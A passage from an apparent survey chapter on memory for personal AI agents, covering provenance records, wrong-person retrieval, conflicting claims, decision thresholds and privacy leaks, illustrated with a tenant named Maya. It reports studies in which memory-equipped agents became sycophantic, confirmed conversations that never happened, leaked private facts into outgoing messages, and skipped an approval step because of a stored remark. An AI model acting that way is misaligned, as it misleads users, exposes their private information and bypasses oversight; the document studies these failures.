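### MEMIR requires every claim to cite its evidence

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, start from a different problem. Most memory systems store what they observed, what they inferred and what merely helps with searching as the same kind of text, and a model that retrieves it later has to guess which is which. Their system, MEMIR, keeps three kinds of entry:

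- **Evidence** is text copied word for word from the conversation.
- **Cues** are names, times and events that help a search find the right place.
- **Claims** are sentences that a model writes as facts.

Every cue and claim must cite evidence. If S is the set of stored passages and sup(x) is the set of passages that an entry x cites, then

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

Each claim must cite at least one passage, and every passage it cites must be in the store. A search can match any kind of entry, but a matching passage or cue is used only to find the claims linked to it. The system discards matches with no linked claim. The answering model then receives a few claims with their evidence and dates, and is instructed to reply that the evidence is insufficient if these don't settle the question.

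Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions in ten categories about 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. With GPT-4.1-mini, MEMIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the next best system, SimpleMem, averaged 40.7. On abstention questions, which a model should decline because the conversation doesn't contain the answer, MEMIR scored 37.5 and the next best system 25.0. If the categories are equally large, that is a difference of five questions out of 40. With Qwen3-14B, MEMIR's abstention score fell to 15.0, so requiring citations doesn't by itself make a model decline questions it can't answer from the conversation.

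The team also removed parts of the system one at a time: the claims, the cues, the rule requiring matches to pass through a claim, and the grouping of each claim with its evidence. They conclude that these parts make the memory more reliable. None of these tests measured whether MEMIR keeps track of who made a claim.

Its instructions for writing claims suggest that it often won't, because the model must avoid sentences built around words such as "said" or "shared" and "write the underlying fact instead". This works for conversations in which people describe their own lives, since "Joanna wrote a screenplay" is more useful than "Joanna said that she wrote a screenplay". For the landlord's note, however, the same instruction produces "Maya left owing two months' rent", with a correct citation. The answering model also receives the cited passage and might take the words "I believe" into account.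 But agents tend to follow a claim's wording more than the source attached to it, and claims are the only entries that MEMIR treats as facts.

### Agent Zero Memory and the citation lock

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe a system that is closer to Maya's situation, because it reads files and connected services such as Gmail as well as chats. From these it builds a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated notes about the user. Each item x in memory has a provenance record with three parts:

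π(x) = ⟨o(x), t(x), ev(x)⟩

Here o(x) is the item's origin, t(x) is the time the system created it, and ev(x) points to the evidence. The origin is one of five labels: scan, inference, document, dialogue or manual entry.

A rule called the citation lock requires the model to cite only items it opened while working on a question, and to support each claim in its answer with at least one cited item. If the model can't do both, it must decline to answer.

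Zhu and Wu write that this makes fabrication "structurally excluded", which is too strong. Code can guarantee that the model opened everything it cites, but the model can open and cite the right email and still misdescribe it. Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence takes judgement, and the models that Liu and Zhao tested were unreliable at it.

The provenance record also has no field for the speaker, although searches can filter by speaker. The landlord's accusation and the clinic's letter both arrive by email, so they would presumably get the same origin label. The paper defines "factual" memory as whatever the system reads directly from chats, files and other sources, and treats it as true unless the source changes. By that definition, the accusation counts as a permanent fact about Maya, because an email doesn't change after it arrives.

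The curated notes may be safer, but Zhu and Wu describe them in two ways. In one passage, they are a fixed conversion of notes that the user wrote, which would keep the landlord's claims out. In another, a language model distils them from all the material the system has read, which might let those claims in.

Agent Zero Memory scored 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo. In the paper's only ablation, which compared search methods, accuracy on LongMemEval was 95.2% when the model could search by both meaning and keywords, and between 93.4% and 94.0% when it could use only one. Zhu and Wu did not test the system without the citation lock, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

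### What a citation does not prove

A citation shows that someone wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence is true or that the writer was entitled to settle the matter. In the notation from the section on admission, citing the email establishes that the landlord "says" Maya owes rent, but no citation can establish that the landlord "controls" that claim. A citation may even do harm, because "Maya owes two months' rent (email, 2 March)" looks better supported than the same sentence without it.

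Storing sources is still useful. If the builder later decides to trust clinics but not landlords, for example, software can sort the old entries by source. But some part of the system has to decide which questions each speaker has the authority to settle, and neither MEMIR nor Agent Zero Memory describes a step for this.

Their high scores don't resolve the objection, because the tests contain few claims by third parties about the user. LoCoMo uses conversations between two people, and LongMemEval uses chats between a user and an assistant. People in these conversations talk mostly about their own lives, so a system that believes every cited claim will rarely lose a point. SpeakerMem-R1's group chats include remarks by one member about another, but most questions about them ask who said or thought something, not whether an agent should believe it.

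Even the contradictions in these tests can be easier to resolve. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a plan for 3 pm is later moved to 4 pm, and MEMIR correctly answers 4 pm because the plan changed. But when Maya and her landlord disagree about a debt, the more recent message isn't more likely to be true.

### How Wikidata separates evidence from judgement

Wikidata, the public database behind many of the fact boxes on Wikipedia, has dealt with conflicting claims for more than a decade. It stores each claim as a *statement* with a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. Editors can add qualifiers, such as the period in which the statement holds, and references that show the statement's source. Every subject has its own identifier, so two people called Maya Okafor would have different ones.

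A statement also has a *rank* of preferred, normal or deprecated. Simple queries return the preferred statements if there are any and the normal ones otherwise, and leave out deprecated ones. Editors use the rank to record their own judgment of a claim, separately from the reference, which records who made it. If a respected encyclopedia printed the wrong birth date, editors can keep the date with its reference, mark it as deprecated and give the reason.

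An agent could use the same separation, keeping the landlord's claim linked to the email and using a rank to control whether ordinary requests retrieve it. Keeping a rejected claim on file also helps an agent that rereads the mailbox, because it can recognise the claim and avoid admitting it again.

Wikidata's default rank would have to change, however. A new statement there starts at normal rank, so simple queries can return it immediately. That is reasonable for a public database, where many editors can check the references and argue about them, but a private profile has only one user, who may never look at it. A third party's claim about that user should therefore start at a low rank and rise only when the admission policy or the user gives a reason.

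Wikidata also shows that a reference field doesn't guarantee a useful reference. Editors can leave it empty, and some references record only that the value came from an edition of Wikipedia, so a reader has to look there for the real source.

### The cost in tokens and time

The extra fields add few tokens. The full record of the landlord's claim takes a little over 100 tokens, compared with about six for "Owes two months' rent", so retrieving five entries per request adds roughly 500 tokens. Software can avoid most of that increase by keeping the full record in a database and showing the model only the content field, which already names the speaker and preserves the doubt.

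Writing and searching the memory uses many more tokens. Across their three tests, Zheng and colleagues divided all the tokens each system used, including those for building the memory, by the number of questions.

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Keyword search over the original messages | 1,289 |
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 9,713 |
| Mem0 | 14,930 |
| A-Mem | 17,402 |

SpeakerMem-R1 used fewer tokens than Mem0 and A-Mem partly because it read 25 messages or a whole session at a time, while the other two read five messages. The table better supports the conclusion that building derived records of any kind uses several times as many tokens as searching the originals. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that writing several types of entry takes extra computation.

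Agent Zero Memory runs three searches at once for each question, and each search can involve several model calls. On LongMemEval, the typical delay was between 6 and 21 seconds, and a question cost between 0.2 and 5.2 cents, depending on the model. Many people would find 20 seconds too long to wait in a conversation, so a small model first checks whether a request needs memory, and the system skips the searches if it doesn't. A builder can use the record format without these searches.

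### Moving a profile to another company's assistant

Even a careful record is of little use if its fields disappear when the user changes assistants. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for importing memories from other assistants into Gemini, and Google's *ICYMI* (2026) was still promoting it on 19 November. Users can upload a file of their complete chats, or copy a prompt from Gemini, give it to the old assistant and paste the reply back. Xu and colleagues also describe people moving memories between products by pasting text.

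9to5Google's *Gemini now lets you import chats and memory from other AI apps* printed the prompt in full. The prompt instructs the old assistant to summarize what it knows about the person, keep the person's own words where possible, and support each entry with a quotation and a date. It also requires interests to be sustained, "not just owning an object or a one-time purchase", and relationships to be confirmed, which would prevent mistakes described earlier.

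But the format for evidence is always "User said" followed by a quotation, with no place for another speaker. An old assistant that knows about Maya's coeliac test from the clinic's letter must therefore either leave it out or attribute it to her. The prompt also asks the assistant to replace "I" and "you" with "the user", so it has to work out whom each "I" refers to. If it overlooks the quotation marks in Maya's email to Ben, it could write that the user is vegetarian and give as evidence that the user said "I've gone vegetarian" on 14 March, when it was Tunde who said those words that day. The entry would look better supported than most, and the pasted text has no link to the email.

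The text also enters Gemini through a trusted channel. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini puts the pasted reply into a new chat and uses it to remember the details. If Gemini trusted everything in the user's own chat, it would treat anything the old assistant inferred or misattributed as Maya's statement. PerMIT would prevent this by treating pasted text as untrusted.

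Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes the imported material as "key facts" that people have shared with other apps. But Dash and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's saved memories are inferences the user never stated. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) points out that the pasted text in Google's own demonstration describes itself as "a durable synthesis", and argues that such a log contains more of a system's interpretation of what people meant than of what they said.

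When imported notes are wrong, the new assistant needs the original conversations to repair them. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, using 48 invented histories and two small open models. One model took over the other's notes and tried to improve them enough to reach 90% of the accuracy it achieved with its own notes. It failed in all 48 cases without the original history, but with the history it succeeded in 34 of 48 when notes passed in one direction between the models. Uploading complete chats is therefore safer than pasting a summary, although the chats may not include emails that the old assistant read in a connected mailbox.

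Fixed fields transferred between the models much better than free text. When a different model had written the memory, accuracy with fixed fields changed by only 0.04 percentage points. With free-text notes, it shifted by 10 points when one model read the other's notes, and by 13 points the opposite way when they swapped roles. Goyal and Ray add that a fixed format can hold only what its designers provided for, so a format without a speaker field would lose the speaker every time. Xu and colleagues use a shared file format for memories, called Portable Memory, in their benchmark. Software can copy the fields in such a format directly, so no model has to restate them.

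Until products exchange complete records, the receiving assistant can at least record accurately what it received. For the entry about Maya's diet, it would list her previous assistant as the speaker, "reported" as the status, and "Maya's previous assistant recorded that she is vegetarian, and attributed the words 'I've gone vegetarian' to her" as the content. It can then ask Maya whether she eats meat before it books a restaurant.

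## Retrieving a stored claim and acting on it

Even if Maya's agent has stored every claim with the correct speaker, subject, date and status, it can still retrieve the wrong claim for a request, such as one about a different Maya or one unrelated to the task. It can leave the speaker out of its answer, so that "a clinic wrote" becomes "you have". It can also act on a claim when it should have asked a question first.

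### Old facts and other people's facts

Most memory tests check only the final answer. They miss some of these errors because a model may see several conflicting facts and happen to pick the right one. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) inspected the prompt before the model wrote anything. They filled a store with invented messages about meetings, rooms and deadlines, many of which changed over time. Their software then had to find facts for 1,200 unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", and could put up to six facts in each prompt.

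One version of the software kept a slot for each fact, such as the time of Alex's standup, and retired the old value when a new one was stored there. None of the 1,200 prompts then contained an out-of-date value. When the software ignored the slots, 70.3% of prompts did, though this figure is high partly because the test deliberately revised most of its facts.

Finding the right slot for a message is hard. In a test on 1,268 messages, most of them reworded, four language models each missed at most 25 but put between 13 and 93 in the wrong slot, which can silently retire a fact that is still true. A simple rule missed 245 but never chose a wrong slot. With the rule, 78% of prompts contained the current fact and no facts that were old or about the wrong person, compared with 56% to 64% with the models. On conversations from LongMemEval, where nobody had listed the possible slots in advance,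 no method linked more than two of 32 updates to the facts they replaced.

Slots also let the newest claim overwrite earlier ones, which is wrong for a dispute such as the one over Maya's rent. A new claim should replace an old one only if it comes from the same speaker, or from someone who controls the matter in the sense used for admission.

Even with the slots in use, 12.1% of the prompts contained a fact about someone else with the same first name. All 145 errors occurred in the 223 requests where a first name was ambiguous, so the software got about two-thirds of those requests wrong. In 94 of the 145, the right fact ranked first and the wrong person's fact ranked lower, so a builder who checks only the top result would miss the error.

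One remedy is a filter that keeps only facts about the person the user is writing to. In the main test, this removed every fact about the wrong person, but when a request concerned someone else, the software found the current fact only 2.0% of the time. For example, if Maya writes to Ben about Saturday's dinner, the filter would drop the entry about Tunde's diet.

### Working out which Maya

Deng and Sinchaisri had more success with a score that estimates which person a name refers to. For each candidate *e*,

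score(e) = 1 × partner(e) + 1 × link(e) + 0.25 × 2^(−d/30)

P(e) = exp(score(e) / 0.5) / Σ exp(score(x) / 0.5)

Here partner(e) is 1 if the candidate is the person the user is talking or writing to, and 0 otherwise. link(e) is the share of that person's recorded connections that lead to the candidate, so someone they often discuss with the user scores higher. The last term halves every 30 days, where *d* is the number of days since the latest fact about the candidate. The second line sums over all candidates *x* to turn the scores into probabilities. The software keeps facts about the most probable candidate and facts that don't concern any candidate.

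With this step, facts about the wrong person appeared in 3.2% of prompts instead of 12.1%, and the software still found the current fact 99.8% of the time.

Item (e) is the fraud conviction of another Maya Okafor. The admission policy keeps it out of the user profile, but suppose the agent has saved the web page in its research notes and recorded the two women as separate people. Maya asks in chat for a short biography. She is the conversation partner, and the latest fact about her is from today, so she scores 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The agent read the page about the other woman 30 days ago, so the other woman scores 0 + 0 + 0.125 = 0.125. The formula gives the user a probability of 90%.

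The margin is much narrower if Maya is writing to a letting agency for the first time. The partner is now the agency, which has no recorded connection to either woman, so only the last term differs. The user scores 0.25 and the stranger 0.125, which gives the user 56%. If the agent had read the page today and last stored a fact about its user a month ago, the stranger would score higher, and the stranger's conviction could end up in Maya's rental application.

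An agent shouldn't have to guess who its user is, so the software can give every entry about Maya an identifier tied to her account and use only those entries when it writes about her. The score is more useful for telling apart the people called Alex in her mailbox. A builder can also require a minimum probability before the software uses a fact. However, when Deng and Sinchaisri set the minimum at 0.7 for a related check, the software returned nothing for 25.7% of the requests it could have answered.

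The formula cannot help if the store has already merged two people under one name. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten LoCoMo conversations in a single store, where three different speakers were called John. For questions about speakers who shared a first name, 54.3% of prompts included a fact from another such speaker's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%. The identity score could not distinguish the Johns because the store listed only one "john". An agent that files the conviction under just the name "Maya Okafor" has the same problem.

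Models do not repeat every error in their prompts. In 240 requests from the main test, 12.5% of prompts contained a wrong-person fact, but a small Qwen model wrote one in only 1.3% of its replies. On a harder set of 180 requests, where people with the same first name had nearly identical facts, two small models wrote the other person's value about a third of the time. Identity scoring did not lower that rate, because the remaining errors came from the 60 requests for which the store had no answer. For those requests, the software supplied the other person's fact, and the models used it.

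A stricter check returned a fact only if it answered the exact question about the right person. With this check, 97% to 100% of the replies on the harder set were correct. But it relied on a list of the six kinds of question in the test, and on LoCoMo a version without such a list refused 73.9% of the questions it could have answered. The tests used small models and mostly artificial messages, so these rates are weak evidence about current products, but every builder has to let a search return nothing.

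### Claims that have nothing to do with the request

A search can also return a fact about the right person that doesn't belong in the answer. Most systems rank entries by how similar their text is to the request, but similar text may come from a different part of the person's life. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a private medical condition that enters a work email. Maya's agent would make this mistake if it mentioned her coeliac test in a message to her manager about a team lunch she isn't attending.

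The tests covered six models with three memory systems and the OpenClaw agent. The rate at which facts from unrelated areas influenced answers ranged from 2% or less with GPT-5.1 to between 71% and 81% with Qwen-3-8B. Memory also changed the settings agents chose when they used tools. For instance, a stored remark that the user is impatient could lead an agent to skip an approval step in an unrelated job. Averaged over the six models, the rate of such failures rose from about 39% without memory to between 61% and 76% with it.

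Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found much the same in conversation. In one example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping personal details out of such answers. With memory, it scored between 38 and 78, depending on the memory system. These systems returned entries even when nothing in the store was relevant, and the models gave those entries more than twice as much attention as they gave the question.

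Instructing the model to ignore irrelevant entries helps only a little. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of filtering or condensing entries before the model answered, but the most effective ones also tended to make the agent worse at using memories it needed. A trained filter may do better. Zhang and colleagues placed a small network, MemGate, between the search and the model. With GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, it reduced leakage between unrelated areas from 27.0% to 3.5%, and the score on LoCoMo rose slightly. But MemGate filters entries by whether they suit the request, not by who made the claim, so the landlord's accusation could easily pass when Maya asks for help with a rental application.

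### Agreeing with the user too readily

Memory also makes models more *sycophantic*, meaning they agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the average failure rate was 19.3% without memory and roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. (Averaging their results for individual models gives slightly higher rates with memory, 39.8% to 45.1%.) The effect again varied greatly by model. GPT-5.1's failure rate rose from 2.5% to at most 8.5%, while Qwen-3-8B's rose from 30.5% to as much as 90%.

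For Maya, this means a correct record can still lead to a bad answer. Her profile may correctly record that she said she owes no rent. If she then asks whether she can ignore the landlord's note, a sycophantic agent may treat her claim as settled and reassure her, when it should suggest that she check her bank statements.

A model may even agree that the user said something they never said. *OP-Bench* tests for this with 200 questions, such as "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?", where the agent has no record of being told this. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.45 for resisting these suggestions without memory and only 22.2 to 26.8 with it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model without memory can always reply that it remembers nothing. Some models also did badly without memory, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 26.4.

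Still, an agent with a store can search it for the conversation, so it has less excuse for inventing one. The error can also become permanent. If Maya asks, "Remember I told you the landlord dropped the claim?" and the agent replies "Yes", a later consolidation may treat that reply as confirmation of an earlier conversation. The agent should instead say it has no record of her telling it this, and record that she has told it now. She may well have told somebody else before.

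### When two entries disagree

A store that keeps third parties' claims will contain contradictions. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes facts that have changed, facts that the user has corrected, and facts that hold in different circumstances, and argues that always keeping the newest version doesn't work for all three. The rent dispute fits none of these cases, because either Maya or the landlord is wrong and nothing in the store shows which.

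Some systems would pick one anyway. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) describes a design that keeps the higher-priority entry when two contradict each other, or the more recently updated one if both are of the same type and still valid. Under that rule, the agent would treat Maya as owing nothing until the landlord emailed again to say she owed money.

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a test built from 541 conflicts that the stored evidence cannot resolve. In 227 of them, the sources disagree. In one case, two bank employees have told a shop owner that she has a business account, but a printed summary from her accountant lists it as personal. The agent should keep both claims and suggest that she get written confirmation, since two spoken assurances don't outweigh a document. In another, a clinic's record rules out ibuprofen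 for a child, but the mother suspects that the clinic has mixed in the record of a patient with a similar name. Even a trusted source can attribute a fact to the wrong person, so the agent should recommend checking with the paediatrician before anyone relies on either version.

Five models received all the relevant memories, and two other models graded their answers out of 20. The best model averaged less than 15. All five noticed conflicts more reliably than they asked for the information needed to resolve them. Memory systems made the task harder by losing one side of a conflict. When the systems had to extract the memories from conversations, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-Mem and MemOS in fewer than half.

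Yang and colleagues then had the models choose an action before writing an answer. A model could commit to one version, give a conditional answer, ask the user, check a source, postpone the decision, or try something reversible. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check in 74% of cases where sources disagreed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to one version in 40%. Choosing an action first improved Sonnet 5's answers. But every conflict in TANGLE is unresolvable, so the test cannot show whether an agent asks when it already has enough evidence.

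As when admitting a claim, the agent should keep both versions and ask only when the answer would change what it does next. Maya's agent can store the disputed debt for months without mentioning it, but the dispute becomes relevant once she asks for help with a rental application.

If Ben writes that Maya loves jazz, the agent should ask Maya whether that's true. For a claim about the rent, it should check payment records. A second source of that kind restored correct decisions in Kwon's tests. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) used 70 test items to see whether models know when to ask the user and when to check an outside source. The models recognised the need to check a source more often than the need to ask the user. With a written policy, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 18 of the items that required checking a source right, but only 8 of the 12 that required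 asking the user. With so few items, most of these differences could be due to chance.

Sonnet chose correctly on 81% of items when it only had to name an action, but on 53% when it had to call the matching tool. The instructions also differed, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. Builders should test these decisions the way their product makes them.

### Two emails and one rumour

Suppose Maya's agent finds a second email about the rent, in which the new manager of her old building writes, "I gather she left owing two months." A second person making the same accusation may well make a model more likely to accept it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts with different sources. The models' answers generally favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible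 source's claim could reverse that pattern.

Counting how many sources support a claim is a poor way to judge it, even when the sources haven't copied one another. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) tested this in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, using questions about invented people's habits and five kinds of record, such as plans, self-reports and device logs. A majority vote was right about 69% of the time, because several records with the same bias can outvote an accurate one. Using the best single source for each question was right 77.3% of the time, and software that had learned each source's typical errors was right 80.3% of the time.

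A short calculation shows why the manager's email may add nothing. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new report changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(report if the debt is real) / P(report if it is not)

Suppose that before any email arrived, the chance that Maya owed rent was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and that the landlord was four times more likely to write the note if the debt was real than if it wasn't. The note raises the odds to even, or 50%. If the manager had independently checked the accounts, and that report was equally strong evidence, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%.

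But if the manager only passed on what the landlord had told them, they would have written the same email whether or not the debt was real. The last fraction is then 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

To avoid this mistake, the agent can use the record described earlier to group reports by original speaker and check the field "how the speaker knows" for independent evidence. "I gather" suggests hearsay, so the agent should count this email and the landlord's as one report unless it learns that the manager checked the accounts.

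### How sure the agent should be before it acts

A probability of 50% might be plenty for one action and far too low for another. To decide, the agent has to compare two possible mistakes. It can act on a claim that is false, or fail to act on one that is true. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the cost of acting wrongly and *N* the cost of wrongly not acting. The average cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the average cost of not acting is p × N. Acting is better when the first is smaller, which rearranges to

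p > A / (A + N)

The table applies this to Maya. The costs are invented and have no unit, since only their ratio matters. The clinic's letter gets 95% rather than 100% because the email could be forged or the sample mixed up.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly not acting | Needed probability | Estimated probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid gluten when booking a meal | 1 (fewer restaurants to choose from) | 50 (Maya becomes ill) | 2% | 95% | Act |
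| Tell a new landlord about the debt | 95 (Maya loses the flat over a false claim) | 5 (the new landlord misses a real debt) | 95% | 50% | Do not act |
| Suggest that Maya check her bank statements | 1 (a few wasted minutes) | 9 (a real debt grows) | 10% | 50% | Act |

The same claim about the debt is strong enough for a private reminder to Maya but much too weak to pass on to a landlord. Independent confirmation from the manager would raise the probability to 80%, still below the 95% threshold. The exact harms are debatable, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If silence about a real debt were four times as harmful as assumed, the threshold would fall only to 83%. This helps in practice because nobody can give an agent precise probabilities for such claims, and models' own confidence is a poor substitute.

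The rule covers only evidence, so even if the agent were certain of the debt, it would still need Maya's approval to tell anyone. The next section covers the legal risks. If an application form has a question about unpaid rent, the agent should leave it for her to answer instead of writing "none".

Low thresholds can also restrict the user too much. At 2%, almost any rumour that Maya has an allergy would be enough to limit her meals, and a few such rumours could leave her very little to eat. The agent can ask her instead. If we assume that her reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when it causes a smaller loss than the average loss from the better of the other two options. Suppose one question counts as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. Avoiding gluten because of the clinic's letter has an average loss of 0.05 per meal, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer will apply to more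 than ten dinners. The agent can therefore book a suitable restaurant tonight and ask at a convenient moment whether to keep avoiding gluten.

Li and colleagues similarly favour the weaker commitment in their test when two actions seem equally justified. They assume that a wrong lasting entry does more harm than an unnecessary question, but did not measure the harm from either. A builder could start measuring this by counting how often users ignore questions or reverse the agent's actions.

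### Wording the answer

When an agent uses a stored claim in an answer, it rewords the claim and can leave out who made it and how uncertain it is, just as it can when summarizing. The claim then stays in the chat history without those details, and the agent may later save it as a fact.

Attributing every detail would make the agent tiresome to use. Maya doesn't need to hear about her clinic each time she books lunch. The agent should say who made a claim when the claim answers her question, when it first changes what the agent does, or when someone disputes it. It should include the date if the claim may have expired. Whenever it mentions an accusation, it should include any doubt about it.

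| Situation | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| First booking after the clinic's letter | "I looked for places with gluten-free food because of your clinic's letter of 20 March. Should I keep doing that?" |
| Later bookings, once Maya has agreed | "This one has a good gluten-free menu." |
| Dinner with Tunde | "I picked somewhere with vegetarian dishes, since you told Ben in March that Tunde had stopped eating meat." |
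| Maya asks whether she owes anyone money | "Your former landlord wrote on 2 March that they believe you left owing two months' rent, unless the deposit covered it. I haven't found anything that confirms it." |
| Maya disputes the test result | "The clinic's letter gives a positive result, but you've told me it was negative. I'll avoid gluten tonight. Could you check with them?" |
| Maya refers to a conversation that isn't in the store | "I don't have a record of you telling me that, but I can note it now." |

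Because "you told me" names Maya as the speaker, the agent should use it only when the record lists her as the speaker and her chat with the agent as the original source. Maya told Ben about Tunde's diet, so the agent can write "you told Ben" for that claim.

Software can do some of this work by showing a small link next to a sentence that relies on a stored claim, then filling in the speaker and date from the record when Maya opens it. The sentence itself must still express the doubt, because many people will never open the link, and anyone who copies the answer into an email will lose it.

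## Privacy and defamation when the agent repeats a claim

The answers suggested above all go to Maya. An agent that also writes email and fills in forms can send the same claims to other people, and she might lose a flat or a job as a result. Careful wording prevents only some of this damage, because a true claim can breach someone's privacy and a correctly attributed one can still be defamatory.

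Repeating a claim can harm the user, the person who made the claim, and strangers. Maya is harmed if a new landlord reads what the old one wrote about her, or if her manager learns her test result. People who wrote in confidence can be harmed too. Tunde sent his text to his sister and the former landlord sent the note to a letting agency, so neither expected an agent to quote them elsewhere. The other Maya Okafor has no connection to the agent, but if it attaches her record to its user, it spreads news of her conviction to people who had never heard of her, and they blame the user for it.

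A privacy complaint is about information reaching the wrong recipient, and truth is no defence, whereas a defamation complaint is about somebody spreading a damaging falsehood. Data-protection law adds duties of accuracy and erasure, which the next section covers.

### Why a true claim can be a wrongful disclosure

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. On this view, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't made it public, and someone who passes the information to an employer breaks the norms of the doctor's office. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that the theory has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting, so a patient discusses symptoms, but not salary, with a doctor. Norms of distribution cover whether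 people may pass the information on.

To apply the theory, an agent needs five facts about a message: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition the sender shares it. A change in any of these can make an acceptable disclosure wrongful. The table shows this for item (d), the clinic's letter about Maya's coeliac disease.

| Sender and recipient | Information | Reason for sending it | Acceptable? |
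|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic to Maya | Her test showed coeliac disease | Medical care, in confidence | Yes |
| The agent to a restaurant | One guest needs a gluten-free meal | Maya asked for a booking | Yes |
| The agent to a restaurant | A clinic wrote that Maya's test showed coeliac disease | Maya asked for a booking | No, the restaurant needs only the meal request |
| The agent to a new landlord | A clinic wrote that Maya's test showed coeliac disease | Maya is applying for a flat | No |

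In the last row, the claim is true, up to date and correctly attributed, so the agent has made none of the four mistakes described at the start, but it has still wronged Maya. The attribution makes the disclosure slightly worse, because it reveals that she had a medical test. Likewise, if the agent names the former landlord in a message to someone else, it reveals a private reference as well as the accusation. The agent should therefore keep the speaker's name in the stored record but not automatically copy it into outgoing messages.

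The theory relies on norms that people already share. These are clearest in the professions, and Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine. Most messages in a mailbox have no such written rules, and people may reasonably disagree about whether Maya's agent can mention Tunde's diet to her friends. A builder can start from the audience of the original text, which the agent has already identified to work out what "you" means. The clinic wrote to Maya, so the agent discusses the letter only with her unless she instructs it to tell someone else.

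### How often models share too much

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used this theory to test models with lasting memory. It gave each of 10 fictional people about 147 stored facts, on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model received all of the person's facts and had to write a complete message to the recipient.

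For the test, GPT-5 judged whether each fact belonged in each message. It did this while playing three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned. It judged each pairing of fact and message ten times in each role, and the team kept only the unanimous verdicts. An average task had about 7 facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out.

Each model wrote five messages per task, and DeepSeek-R1 checked which facts they revealed. The results have two parts:

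violation = share of facts revealed at least once in a task where they were inappropriate

completeness = average share of the necessary facts that a message included

| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
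| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The violation rate measures how often a fact leaked at least once across all of a person's messages, not the share of messages that contained a leak. The average fact was inappropriate in about 26 of a person's tasks, or 130 messages. If each of those messages independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. Even Qwen's result is therefore compatible with a low leak rate per message. The cumulative rate still matters because even a single leak can't be undone.

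When GPT-5 wrote one message per task, it had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five messages per task, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts in different messages. A real agent would usually send only one of its five drafts, so 9.6% is the better guide to what recipients would see.

Some of the leaks were serious. In a message to a landlord about a lease, a model disclosed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended and gave the date. Another message gave a company's benefits office the file number of the user's divorce case. Models often chose information from the right area of the user's life but included too much of it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary facts about the user's finances but also leaked 14% of the inappropriate ones.

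Instructions to share less made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts as well as private ones. Reasoning before answering worked better, reducing leaks while barely affecting completeness in a comparison of two versions of a Qwen model. GPT-5's leaks increased steadily as more facts that were inappropriate to share were added to memory, which is another reason not to store everything.

The test has some weaknesses. The people are invented, GPT-5 assigned the labels and was also tested, and all eight models are now old. The models were also given every stored fact at once, whereas many products retrieve only a few. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the test for its main experiments because many of the test's facts make sense only alongside others, and because much of the published data lacks labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some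 labels may be missing deliberately, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left out those on which their three roles disagreed.

Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond this one test. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues found violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% among agents in simulated office work. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can worsen its judgement about what to share. Such a model might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A builder who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards.

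### Whether the agent knows who is asking

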